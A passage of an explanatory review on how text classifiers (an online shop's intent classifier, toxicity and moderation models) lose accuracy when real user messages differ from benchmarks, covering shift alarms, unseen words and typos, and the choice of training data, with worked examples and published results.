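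Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a similar failure in a classifier of toxic comments. They simulated an update of the underlying language model by adding noise to the numbers that represent each comment. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about what guessing would give, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. This is weaker evidence about user questions, because the comments themselves never changed. The researchers also note that real updates may have different effects.

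The noise was also larger than their description suggests. They describe a magnitude of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but their formula for random noise changes each of roughly 900 numbers by about 0.02, so the noise vector is about 0.6 times as long as the original. The experiment still shows that confidence can stay high after the inputs have lost nearly all their information, because logistic regression gives an extreme probability whenever the weighted sum is large, even if the sum no longer means anything.

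Another approach is to compare two classifiers. When they give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of customers' questions, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. Calculating this limit requires no labels, but it assumes that each question has one correct answer.

Disagreement gives no lower limit on accuracy, because both classifiers can make the same mistake. If they erred independently and never chose the same wrong intent, 30% disagreement would mean that each was about 84% accurate. But two classifiers trained on the same benchmark may both have learned to treat "please" as a sign of cancellation. They would then agree on many wrong answers and be less accurate than this estimate. Disagreement is more useful as a warning that customers' questions differ from the benchmark in some important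 way, for example when it rises from 4% on benchmark questions to 30% on customers' questions.

The shop can also use confidence and agreement to decide which messages to label. It can group messages into strata by these measures, label more of those with low confidence or conflicting predictions, and weight the results as before. If the confidence turns out to be misplaced, the interval will be wider than it might have been, but the estimate will not be biased as long as the shop also labels some high-confidence messages.

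### Shift alarms

A shift alarm monitors a classifier in use and warns when its inputs or scores start to look different. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that compares the latest scores with a fixed set from an earlier period, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores that are at most x. Suppose 90% of the abuse filter's earlier scores were at most 0.2, but only 65% of its latest 100 scores are. If the difference is no larger at any other value of x, D is 0.25. The alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold, which Leong set by running the monitor on 50 streams of prompts in which nothing had changed.

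In each test run, 500 harmless prompts were followed by 300 from a different collection. Leong did 800 runs, covering every combination of four safety classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to go off. It went off at some point in all 800 runs, so the failures were false alarms rather than missed changes. On the unchanged streams, the false alarm rate was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

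These were large and sudden changes. The second part of each stream consisted mostly of harmful prompts, so the mix of classes changed along with the wording. Even a perfect safety classifier would give such prompts higher scores and set off the alarm. Leong says that the test measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

Varied harmless prompts can also cause false alarms. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, creative writing and programming. For the one classifier tested on this mixture, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A shop that set its threshold on benchmark questions could have the same problem once its chatbot went live, and would need to reset the threshold using ordinary customer messages.

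An alarm on the shop's intent scores would probably go off after the botched sale, which lowered accuracy, but a rise in delivery questions could also set it off while accuracy improved. If the shop changed its policy on returned parcels, some of the classifier's answers would become wrong, but the scores would stay the same and the alarm would not go off. The shop can use an alarm to decide when to label an extra sample of messages, but it also needs to label samples at regular intervals and after every policy change.

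## Vocabulary coverage and what happens to unseen words

Users' questions contain words that the training data don't, such as misspellings, slang and the names of new products. Counting these words requires no labels, so this difference between a benchmark and real questions is among the easiest to measure. How much unseen words lower accuracy depends on how the classifier handles them and whether they help determine the correct label.

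### Counting the words

Vocabulary coverage is the share of words in user questions that also occur in the training data. It can be a share of distinct words, each counted once, or of running words, where every occurrence counts. Suppose five customers write:

- where is my parcel
- wheres my parcle
- is my kelvio kettle late
- my parcel is late
- is my refund late

Kelvio is a fictional brand that the shop has just started to sell. The messages contain ten distinct words, and the training data lack four of them: "wheres", "parcle", "kelvio" and "kettle". Coverage by distinct words is therefore 60%. Of the 20 running words, 16 occur in the training data, so coverage by running words is 80%. Coverage by running words is usually higher because common words such as "my" recur and are almost always in the training data.

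Even high coverage can leave many messages with an unseen word. Here, two of the five messages contain one. If the vocabulary covered 90% of running words and the unseen words were scattered at random, about half of all seven-word questions would contain at least one (1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%).

The out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate is the share of running words for which the model has no entry of its own. It depends on both the model and the training data. A word-count model built from the shop's questions lacks all four words, so its OOV rate is 4/20, or 20%. A model that uses word vectors pretrained on general text probably has an entry for "kettle", which would make its OOV rate 15%, although the shop's own questions still cover 80% of the running words.

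Neither measure detects a typing error that produces another known word, such as "trail" for "trial" in one of the HINT3 questions.

### An unseen word in three kinds of model

A word-count model drops any word it has no entry for. Take the logistic regression from earlier, in which "parcel" has a weight of 2.1 for delivery and 0.3 for return, and "my" has a weight of 0.1 for delivery. Let "cancel" have a weight of 3.0 for cancellation, and set all other weights and the constants to 0. For "cancel my parcel", cancellation gets a share of 0.62 and delivery 0.28. If the customer types "cancle my parcel", the model has only "my parcel" to work with:

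exp(2.2) / (exp(2.2) + exp(0.3) + 3) = 9.03 / 13.38 = 0.67

Delivery's share is now above the shop's threshold of 0.5, so the customer gets an answer about deliveries. "Wheres my parcle" does less harm. The classifier drops every word except "my", delivery's share is 0.22, and the question goes to a human. A dropped word can cause a rejection or a confident mistake, depending on the words around it.

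A fixed-embedding model looks up each word in a table of vectors, called embeddings, which developers usually build from a large body of unlabelled text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. If "kettle" is close to "toaster" in the table, the classifier can apply what it learned from questions about toasters to questions about kettles. All words outside the table share a single "unknown" vector. This vector marks where an unknown word appears but not which word it is, so "cancle my kettle" and "retrun my kettle" become the same input.

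A subword model, such as BERT, has a list of word pieces instead. To build such a list, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a large body of text. Common words end up as one piece, and rare words remain in several. BERT's tokeniser takes the longest listed piece that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest. With a small invented list, the shop's words might split like this:

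| Word | Pieces |
|---|---|
| parcel | parcel |
| parcle | par + cle |
| wheres | where + s |
| kelvio | kel + vio |

Developers often give the out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate of a subword model as zero, because it can build any ordinary word from pieces. But the model may not have learned what the word implies for the label. If the training data contain 200 delivery questions with "parcel", the model learns to associate that piece with delivery. It learns much less about "par" and "cle", the pieces of the misspelling "parcle", which also occur in words such as "party" and "uncle". Splitting "wheres" causes less trouble because it preserves "where".

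A pretrained encoder can sometimes make up for a bad split. Its pretraining text contains misspellings, often in the same contexts as the correct spellings, so its output for "track my parcle" may be close to its output for "track my parcel". This is more likely for common misspellings than for rare ones. Another approach is to avoid word pieces, for example by processing text as an image, in which "parcle" looks much like "parcel". *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) notes that typos can change how a model splits familiar words, and compares BERT with image-based models.

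The spelling of a new name doesn't show what it refers to. If Kelvio were a subscription instead of a kettle, "stop my kelvio" would be a cancellation, but the pieces "kel" and "vio" wouldn't indicate that. In "is my kelvio kettle late", the classifier can ignore the brand because "late" is enough to identify a delivery question. Vocabulary coverage treats the unseen name as the same loss in both cases.

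### An unknown "what's"

*A Neural Question Answering System for Basic Questions about Subroutines* (Bansal, Eberhart and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when a question contains an unknown word. It describes a neural network trained to answer programmers' questions about a subroutine, a named block of code. The network handles six types of question, such as what the subroutine does or what type of value it returns. It writes its answer word by word, but like an intent classifier it must first distinguish between types of request.

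Bansal and colleagues had no real questions for training, so they wrote 15 to 25 wordings for each question type and filled them in for about 1.5 million subroutines. The resulting 10.9 million examples cover widely varied code but use at most about 150 question wordings.

Twenty professional programmers asked Bansal and colleagues' system questions in their own words and judged 79% of its responses both relevant and accurate. When one participant asked "what's its purpose?", the system answered "no". When the same participant then asked "what does it do?", it answered that the subroutine sets the domain name. Bansal and colleagues had to limit the system's vocabulary because of computer memory, and they give "what's" as an example of a word outside it. Their standard questions include "What is the return type", so "what is" was presumably in the vocabulary.

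The second question also avoided the word "purpose", so this exchange alone doesn't prove that the contraction caused the error. Bansal and colleagues report a wider pattern, in which accurate but irrelevant answers almost always followed a question with an unknown word. They don't report how often questions with unknown words got good answers, so it's unclear how harmful such words were. But the exchange does show that millions of training examples don't guarantee good coverage if they repeat the same few wordings.

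### Vocabulary drift and classification errors

Coverage treats a word that occurred once in the training data like one that occurred a thousand times. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, propose a measure called vocabulary drift that takes frequency into account. For a text x with n content words, it is

drift(x) = −(1/n) Σ ln P_train(w)

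The sum runs over the content words w in the text, and P_train(w) is the word's share of all content words in the training data. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections, excluding a list of very common words. The published formula lacks the minus sign, but Chang and colleagues call the measure a cross-entropy, which has one. With it, rarer words give a higher drift.

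Suppose the shop's training data contain 10,000 content words, including "parcel" 500 times and "late" 100 times. The drift of "my parcel is late" is then

−½ (ln 0.05 + ln 0.01) = 3.8

In "my parcle is late", the word "parcle" doesn't appear in the training data, so P_train("parcle") is 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single unseen word would make the drift infinite. Chang and colleagues state no rule for this case. The usual solution is smoothing, which gives unseen words a small artificial frequency. If the shop sets that frequency to 1 in 10,000, the drift is 6.9.

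To test the measure, Chang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one kind of text and tested it on others. They used Amazon reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, and the sentence pairs of MNLI. They then tried to predict which test examples each model would get right, using either vocabulary drift or the distance between the trained model's representations of the example and of the training texts. The AUC in the table is calculated with correctly classified examples as the positive class, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

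| Difference between training and test texts | Mean change in accuracy (points) | AUC, vocabulary drift | AUC, distance inside the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product category of the review | −1.04 | 0.570 | 0.822 |
| Year of the review | −0.20 | 0.571 | 0.834 |
| Source of the sentence pair | −1.83 | 0.500 | 0.683 |

Accuracy fell only slightly on average, and in many cases it was higher on the new kind of text. Vocabulary drift was almost useless for finding individual errors. Distance inside the trained model worked much better, probably because training shapes the model's representation around what matters for the label, while vocabulary drift weights every content word equally.

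Vocabulary drift predicted a model's overall accuracy better than distance did. Across product categories, its predictions had 52% of the error that came from assuming accuracy wouldn't change. The figure was 82% across sources of sentence pairs and 106% across years, slightly worse than assuming no change. For predictions based on distance, the figures were 82%, 142% and 237%. A measure can therefore rank individual examples well and still predict the total number of errors poorly.

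Despite these results, unfamiliar words could still cause errors at a help desk. A review usually contains several words that reveal the writer's opinion, so one unknown word seldom matters, while a seven-word question may have only one word that identifies the intent. RoBERTa also had tens of thousands of training examples for each kind of text. On BANKING77, whose questions are much shorter than most reviews, BERT lost almost 12 points on the test questions whose vocabulary was least like that of the training data.

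### Why overlap predicts language-model transfer better

Vocabulary overlap between subject areas was a strong predictor of how well a language model trained on one area performed on another. In *M2D2*, Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) collected 8.5 billion words of Wikipedia articles and academic papers in 145 subject areas. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, further on one area at a time and measured its perplexity on others. Perplexity indicates how uncertain a model is about each next word, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing between 20 equally likely words.

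For each Wikipedia area, Reid and colleagues counted how many of its 1,000 most common nouns were also among the most common nouns in the whole collection. They did the same for verbs, adjectives and names. Models trained on areas with more overlap had lower average perplexity on other areas. Reid and colleagues call the correlation strong for all four word types, but they plot it without giving a coefficient.

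The contrast with Chang and colleagues' results is less surprising than it looks, because a language model has to predict every word. If it gives each word in a text a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10. If one word in ten is unfamiliar and gets a probability of 1/10,000 instead, the perplexity doubles:

10^0.9 × 10,000^0.1 = 20

A classifier has to produce only one label, so an unfamiliar word that has no bearing on that label doesn't change accuracy. Low perplexity on customers' messages is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will label them correctly.

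Reid and colleagues also found that the source of a text often mattered more than its subject. On academic mathematics papers, models trained on academic papers in other subjects had an average perplexity of 15.1, compared with 19.6 for a model trained on Wikipedia's mathematics articles. Training on the same source gave lower perplexity than training on the same subject in eight of ten comparisons, with academic papers on art and philosophy the exceptions. A benchmark about banking may likewise differ a lot from what bank customers type, even though the subject is the same.

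### Typing errors and current models

A misspelt word, unlike a new brand name, usually has a correct form that the model could recover. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model designed mainly for Arabic, distinguishes two cases. If the intended question is still clear, the model should answer it. If the misspelling has more than one plausible correction, the model should ask the user whenever a guess could mislead. For example, a customer who writes "my cod didn't work" may mean a discount code or cash on delivery.

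The developers prepared data for both cases. They trained the final model on 5,131 examples of the first kind, which also included mixed dialects, run-together words and false premises. They built 20,000 examples of the second kind but did not use them in the final training.

Typing errors still make recent language models less accurate, by an amount that depends on the task. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 14.7 points when it reasoned before answering. This was the largest loss among the leading systems tested, although reasoning barely changed the model's accuracy on clean text. Accuracy fell most on school mathematics problems and least on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

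*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates typing errors on the keyboards of different languages. It found that these errors reduced performance most on reasoning and text generation, and that large models were not reliably more robust than small ones.

Choosing an intent is closer to answering a yes-or-no question than to solving a mathematics problem, so these results are mildly encouraging for help desks. But typing errors can do a lot of harm in intent classification too. In the test by Ganesh and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 25.9 points. The test's limit of 20 output tokens may have contributed to this loss, because the model is designed to reason before it answers.

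Even a modest loss of accuracy can make a confidence threshold unreliable. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied two models, Jev and Laya, that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. An operator can set a threshold meant to ensure that, say, 95% of the answers above it are correct. When Brom and Weigang set such a threshold on clean text, accuracy above it fell short of the target on text with ordinary typing errors. They also tested typos chosen to cause errors, and found that a single typo could change even a decision with a probability of 0.9999.

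Training on text with artificial errors raised accuracy on noisy text without lowering it on clean text. Brom and Weigang call these runs exploratory, but the method is easy to try because a program can add the errors to already labelled questions.

Older designs can be much more fragile than language models. *Mind the Gap: Robustness Risks in PII Detection Systems* (2026) compares programs that find personal data, such as names, in text. On text with typing errors, a language model had an F1 of 0.869, compared with 0.659 for Presidio, which relies on fixed patterns, and 0.522 for SpaCy, which uses learned word representations. The paper suggests that the language model was more robust because its internet training text included misspellings. The gap is probably smaller in intent classification, because when a program looks for personal data, the misspelt word can be the item it has to find,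 and the other words can't replace it.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial errors, and the measured loss in accuracy depends on how frequent they are. Suppose a classifier is 20 points less accurate on questions that contain a typo. If customers misspell 2% of words, about 13% of seven-word questions contain a typo, and accuracy falls by 2.6 points. If they misspell 10%, about 52% of those questions contain one, and accuracy falls by 10.4 points. A developer needs to know how often users make mistakes before applying a published accuracy loss to a chatbot.

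### Missing words and missing information

Even if a message such as "it's broken" is spelled correctly and every word in it occurs in the training data, it doesn't indicate whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. A study of aircraft repairs provides evidence on how much such missing information matters compared with missing words.

Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, examined 5,792 repairs of one type of cockpit display made by GE Aerospace. Each repair had three texts: the customer's report of the fault, the technician's report after diagnosis, and a record of the repair. The task was to predict whether the workshop had replaced one of two parts, the other, both or neither. The researchers took the labels from parts transactions, not from the texts. They trained a separate classifier on each kind of text, using the same repairs, labels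 and test split.

| Text | Average length (characters) | Distinct words in all texts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's report | 50 | 2,850 | 0.327 |
| Technician's report | 108 | 1,791 | 0.783 |
| Repair record | 215 | 1,403 | 0.910 |

The customers' reports are the shortest texts but contain the most distinct words, so unseen words seem a likely reason for the low score. Ihshaish and colleagues could test this because they had two sets of embeddings, one built from general text and one from aviation manuals and Wikipedia. Customers' reports had 47.2% fewer out-of-vocabulary (OOV) words with the aviation embeddings than with the general ones.

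That reduction had little effect on accuracy. In cross-validation, macro-F1 on customers' reports was 0.307 with one version of the general embeddings and 0.348 with the aviation ones. The scores in the table already include the aviation embeddings, and the score for customers' reports is still 0.456 below the score for technicians' reports. A word-count model, which needs no embeddings, reached 0.362 to 0.386 with its two better training methods, so a poor choice of neural network doesn't explain the gap either.

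A more likely explanation is that the customer doesn't yet know what is wrong. A customer may report that the display sometimes goes blank in flight, but a technician can write that the processor is faulty and the key panel is fine only after diagnosis. Ihshaish and colleagues caution that the two texts also differ in author, purpose, length and wording. Their experiment doesn't separate these influences, so the 0.456 can't be attributed to missing information alone.

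Ihshaish and colleagues measured the effect of missing words more directly on the repair records. The aviation embeddings have entries for 75 words in these texts that the general ones lack, and 874 of the 1,159 test records contain at least one of them. Macro-F1 was 0.910 with the aviation embeddings and 0.861 with the general ones, a difference of 0.049. When they masked the 75 words in the test records, the score with the aviation embeddings fell to 0.882. The missing words thus account for 0.028 of the difference, though this figure varied between 0.005 and 0.042 across three training runs.

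In the masking experiment, three quarters of the test records lost at least one word, but macro-F1 fell by less than three points. The repair records are long and repetitive, so other words could probably make up for the missing ones. A 50-character customer report has fewer words to compensate, and the experiment did not cover such reports. The experiment removed words only during testing, so it also doesn't show how well the classifier would have done if it had trained without them.

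In a separate test, masking a list of words that state the outcome of the repair lowered the score by 0.038, so the high score on repair records doesn't come mainly from words that give away the answer.

Unseen words were also a poor predictor of which technicians' reports the classifier would get wrong. With the general embeddings, 38.3% of the test reports contained at least one out-of-vocabulary word, compared with only 21% of the 168 misclassified reports that GE engineers reviewed. The engineers concluded that in 126 of these 168 cases the prediction matched the technician's description and the parts transaction did not, so better vocabulary coverage can't fix those errors.

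The study's second dataset contains NASA aviation safety reports, some of which include a main account and a second person's account of the same event. Ihshaish and colleagues trained classifiers on main accounts to recognise events whose primary problem was the aircraft. On the second accounts of the same test events, macro-F1 was 0.165 to 0.187 lower than on the main accounts. The loss was about 0.55 for second accounts of fewer than 25 words, but close to zero for those of more than 150 words. A different writer's choice of words apparently did little harm as long as the account was complete. However, NASA's analysts edit the reports, so the two writers' vocabularies may differ less than those of a benchmark and a chatbot's customers.

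Ihshaish and colleagues also trained classifiers on the second accounts. For events with two accounts, the average scores were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main accounts | Main accounts | 0.82 |
| Main accounts | Second accounts | 0.66 |
| Second accounts | Second accounts | 0.74 |

Training on second accounts recovered about half of the 0.16 loss. The rest remained, which suggests that many of these accounts contain too little information.

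The shop can make a similar comparison with its own labelled sample, in which the classifier got 312 of 400 in-scope questions right. It could correct every misspelling by hand, replace each new brand name with the type of product, and run the classifier again. If the classifier then got 330 right, accuracy would rise from 78% to 82.5%, so these words would explain 4.5 points of the 18-point transfer gap. A second employee could try to choose the intent of the 70 questions still wrong from the text alone. When the employee can't decide, the chatbot needs to ask the customer a question or use the order details, because a larger vocabulary would not supply the missing information.

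## How the choice of training data affects transfer

Some of the questions a classifier gets wrong contain enough information for an employee to label them correctly, and different training data might help with those. The shop could write more questions like the ones it already has, add public datasets, vary the wording, have a language model generate questions, or label some of its customers' real questions. It could also skip training and give a general language model the list of intents.

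### More questions of the same kind

Adding more data of the same kind helps when there is little to begin with, as BERT's results on BANKING77 showed, but it doesn't help a classifier learn features that none of the extra questions contain.

In the earlier COD example, the classifier assigned "my COD order is late" to payment, and more questions of the same kind would not change that. Suppose the shop instead adds k logged delivery questions that contain both "COD" and "late" to the 80 payment questions with "COD" and the ten delivery questions with "late". After the first pass, the weights are

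COD: 0.02 × 0.5 × (80 − k)

late: −0.02 × 0.5 × (10 + k)

and "my COD order is late" scores 0.01 × (70 − 2k). The score turns negative, which means delivery, when k reaches 36. If training continues for long enough, a single such question will do, because the weights then fit every training question only if "late" outweighs "COD".

### One model, eight training sets

The ToxicChat dataset shows how much the source of the training data can matter. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it from 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of these prompts, 7.1% are toxic. The researchers used one random half of the dataset for training and the other for testing.

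The table compares RoBERTa models trained on each of six existing datasets, on all six together, and on the training half of ToxicChat. The results are percentages on the ToxicChat test prompts, averaged over five random seeds.

| Training data | Kind of text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HSTA | Twitter posts | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
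| Jigsaw | Online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen | Text generated by GPT-3 | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Text from web pages | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse | Conversations with three chatbots | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| All six combined | | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts to Vicuna | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

RoBERTa is an old model, so the scores are out of date. The comparison is still useful because all eight classifiers were scored on the same test, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. The amount of training data doesn't explain them either, because Lin and colleagues cut the larger datasets down to a similar size, and the training half of ToxicChat has only about 5,100 prompts.

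The best of the six sources was ConvAbuse, whose setting is most like Vicuna's. Lin and colleagues point out that people on social media mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A toxic request can therefore be polite, and a classifier that has learned to recognise insults in comments will miss it.

### Why the combination did worse than its best part

A classifier trained on pooled data learns an average of what its sources teach. If α_i(x) is the share of the pooled examples of text x that come from source i, then the label probabilities in the pool are

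P_pool(y|x) = Σ_i α_i(x) · P_i(y|x)

Suppose the shop has 100 questions like "I sent it back, where's my money?" and labels 90 as returns and 10 as refunds. It adds a public dataset with 300 such questions, 30 labelled as returns and 270 as refunds. Only 120 of the combined 400 (30%) are then labelled as returns, so a classifier trained on all of them predicts "refund". Training on the shop's questions alone would have led it to predict "return", as the shop wants.

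The six toxicity datasets could conflict in the same way, since each defines what to flag differently. The combination also included the film reviews, even though a classifier trained on them alone didn't correctly flag a single toxic prompt. Lin and colleagues didn't test which source hurt performance, for example by leaving the reviews out.

ConvAbuse's lead over the six sources combined is uncertain because its F1 had a standard deviation of 8.0 across seeds. RealToxicityPrompts is a more reliable example of one source beating all six, with a lead of 5.0 points and a standard deviation of 1.4.

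Pooling datasets can also leave a large gap when the sources are more relevant. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained malicious-prompt classifiers on many datasets for that same task. The classifiers still performed worse on the dataset left out of training, and seven standard remedies, including rebalancing the sources, did not close the gap.

### Labels, the filter and the threshold

Part of ToxicChat's advantage comes from its labels. Lin and colleagues took their definition of undesired content from earlier research on offensive language, whereas HSTA marks hate speech and RealToxicityPrompts covers content ranging from threats to flirtation. A classifier trained on ToxicChat learns both its annotators' rules and its users' wording, and the F1 scores don't measure the two effects separately.

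Later researchers have disagreed with some of the labels. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging text against a written policy, audits such disagreements. It attributes them largely to noisy conversations and differences in what is being judged, such as the user's intention or the chatbot's response, rather than to isolated annotator mistakes. Policies also set different limits for sexual content.

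The sample probably also counts some toxic prompts as harmless. To save work, Lin and colleagues first ran the prompts through Perspective API, a moderation tool trained on public comments, and accepted any that scored below about 0.037 as harmless. This cleared 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts. In a trial sample labelled by hand, the rule missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. The missed prompts are ones that a tool trained on comments can't recognise, so counting them as harmless probably inflates the scores of classifiers trained on similar comments.

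The F1 scores cover only the prompts that people labelled, about 13% of which are toxic. The share is lower across all prompts, which include those cleared without human labelling. Precision would therefore be lower too if the classifiers wrongly flagged the cleared prompts as often as the labelled non-toxic ones. The F1 of the classifier trained on ToxicChat would then be about 65 instead of 72. The cleared prompts are probably easier to classify, so the true figure should lie between the two.

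Perspective API's results show that the choice of threshold can matter a lot. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, it found only 2.7% of the toxic prompts. At 0.037, it caught 47 of the 48 toxic prompts in the trial, but it also held back 39% of the first batch for human review. Badly chosen thresholds may also explain some of the differences between training sources. Lin and colleagues did not publish AUCs, which would have shown how well each classifier ranked the prompts.

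### Newer moderation models on ToxicChat

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 moderation models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on ToxicChat. They trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples from two other safety datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. They treat ToxicChat as new to all 13 models, though they note that some of the models' training data are not public.

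*GuardReasoner* (2025) lists the ToxicChat training set among its sources, so its ToxicChat score measures in-distribution performance rather than transfer. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) marks the scores of GuardReasoner and two related models, CoLaGuard and LatentGuard, as in-domain for this reason.

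A third group of models gets a written policy in the prompt. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports ToxicChat scores for several models that received a short policy written by hand. The report doesn't state whether ToxicChat was in any of their training data.

| Model | F1 on ToxicChat | ToxicChat in training data |
|---|---|---|
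| LR-GUARD, trained on ToxicChat | 83.7 | Yes |
| LatentGuard 8B | 81.2 | Yes, with other sources |
| GPT-5 Thinking, with a policy | 81.0 | Not stated |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with a policy | 79.9 | Not stated |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 77.6 | No |
| NemoGuard 8B | 76.8 | Treated as new |
| gpt-oss-20b, with a policy | 75.9 | Not stated |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 74.8 | Yes, with other sources |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.6 | Treated as new |
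| Qwen3Guard 4B | 69.0 | Treated as new |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.2 | Treated as new |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 17.0 | Treated as new |

These scores come from three studies that may have prepared the test set differently, so small differences mean little. But several of the newer models, which presumably never trained on ToxicChat, score higher on its test set than RoBERTa did after training on ToxicChat.

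The threshold is still a problem. Of the 13 models that Lek and colleagues tested, Qwen3Guard 4B ranked the prompts best, with an average precision of 90.5% compared with 84.5% for LLaDA-Guard. But its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was almost nine points lower than LLaDA-Guard's.

Qwen3Guard has two settings, one that counts controversial text as unsafe and one that counts it as safe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), switching from the unsafe setting to the safe one lowered the 4B model's F1 on a multilingual benchmark by 13 to 44 points, depending on the language. The report's averages use whichever setting scored better on each benchmark, and finding the better setting requires labelled data.

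Islam and colleagues ran the closest modern counterpart to the RoBERTa experiment. They trained LR-GUARD, which is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, separately on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
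| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On ToxicChat, the versions trained on other sources were 13 and 14 points worse than the version trained on ToxicChat. RoBERTa trained on the best other source was over 20 points worse than RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat. A larger model and more relevant training data seem to have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

The version trained on real user prompts (last row) was the worst of the three on both other datasets, so such prompts are not better training data in general. Even on ToxicChat, they do not always give a large advantage. In the same comparison, a small classifier called LEG had an F1 of 68.7 after training on ToxicChat and 67.6 after training on Aegis 2.0. For a larger version of LEG, the difference was 8.6 points.

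### Detectors that transfer between question datasets

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer on a different task. They trained small detectors that use a language model's internal activations as it processes a question to predict whether it will answer correctly. They used four datasets: trivia questions (TriviaQA), Google searches (NQ-Open), questions collected through Google's search suggestions (WebQuestions) and professional multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro).

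When the researchers trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, it was between 0.82 and 0.87. The same-dataset results have a slight advantage because the researchers chose the best layer of the model for each dataset, but used one fixed layer for the transfer tests.

Several things make this task easier to transfer than toxicity detection. The label has the same meaning in every dataset, because one language model judged every answer against a reference. The detectors all read the same model, and its signs of uncertainty may not depend much on who wrote the question. AUC also ignores the threshold and the base rate. The base rate varied a lot, with the model answering 57% of the trivia questions correctly but only 31% of the Google searches.

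Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained a detector on all four datasets together and found that it did well on each. They take this as a sign that the detector learned features that don't depend on the dataset. But its training data included questions from every dataset it was tested on, so the result doesn't measure transfer to a new dataset. Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth would measure that.

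### Questions generated by a language model

A language model can write thousands of training questions from the definitions of the intents alone. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) generated such questions for a live trip-planning chatbot and for SGD, a public collection of dialogues. They trained two small models on the generated data and tested the models on messages from people.

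They also generated smaller sets of 1,000 dialogues to compare different instructions. Some instructions varied the topic, such as the destination or the number of travellers. Others varied the style, for example by asking for short keyword queries, commands or slang. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last four columns cover the smaller sets.

| Test data and model | Human training data | Full generated set | No variation | Topic | Style | Both |
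|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner, Llama 1B | 84.3 | 76.5 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Trip planner, DistilRoBERTa | 85.1 | 73.5 | 63.4 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| SGD, Llama 1B | 87.5 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| SGD, DistilRoBERTa | 92.8 | 83.2 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 78.5 |

Classifiers trained on generated data were 6 to 12 points less accurate than those trained on human data. Varying the style of the generated data improved accuracy in all four cases, by 1.8 to 9.1 points. Varying the topic helped Llama but made DistilRoBERTa worse. The style result is consistent with the HINT3 experiment, in which chatbots became less accurate after researchers removed paraphrases from their training questions.

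Generated training data can be better than human data for rare intents. More than half of the trip planner's human training messages belong to one intent, and four intents have fewer than 35 examples each. A developer can generate as many examples of each intent as they want. Llama's macro-F1, which counts every intent equally, was 0.788 with generated data and 0.728 with human data, although its accuracy was lower with generated data.

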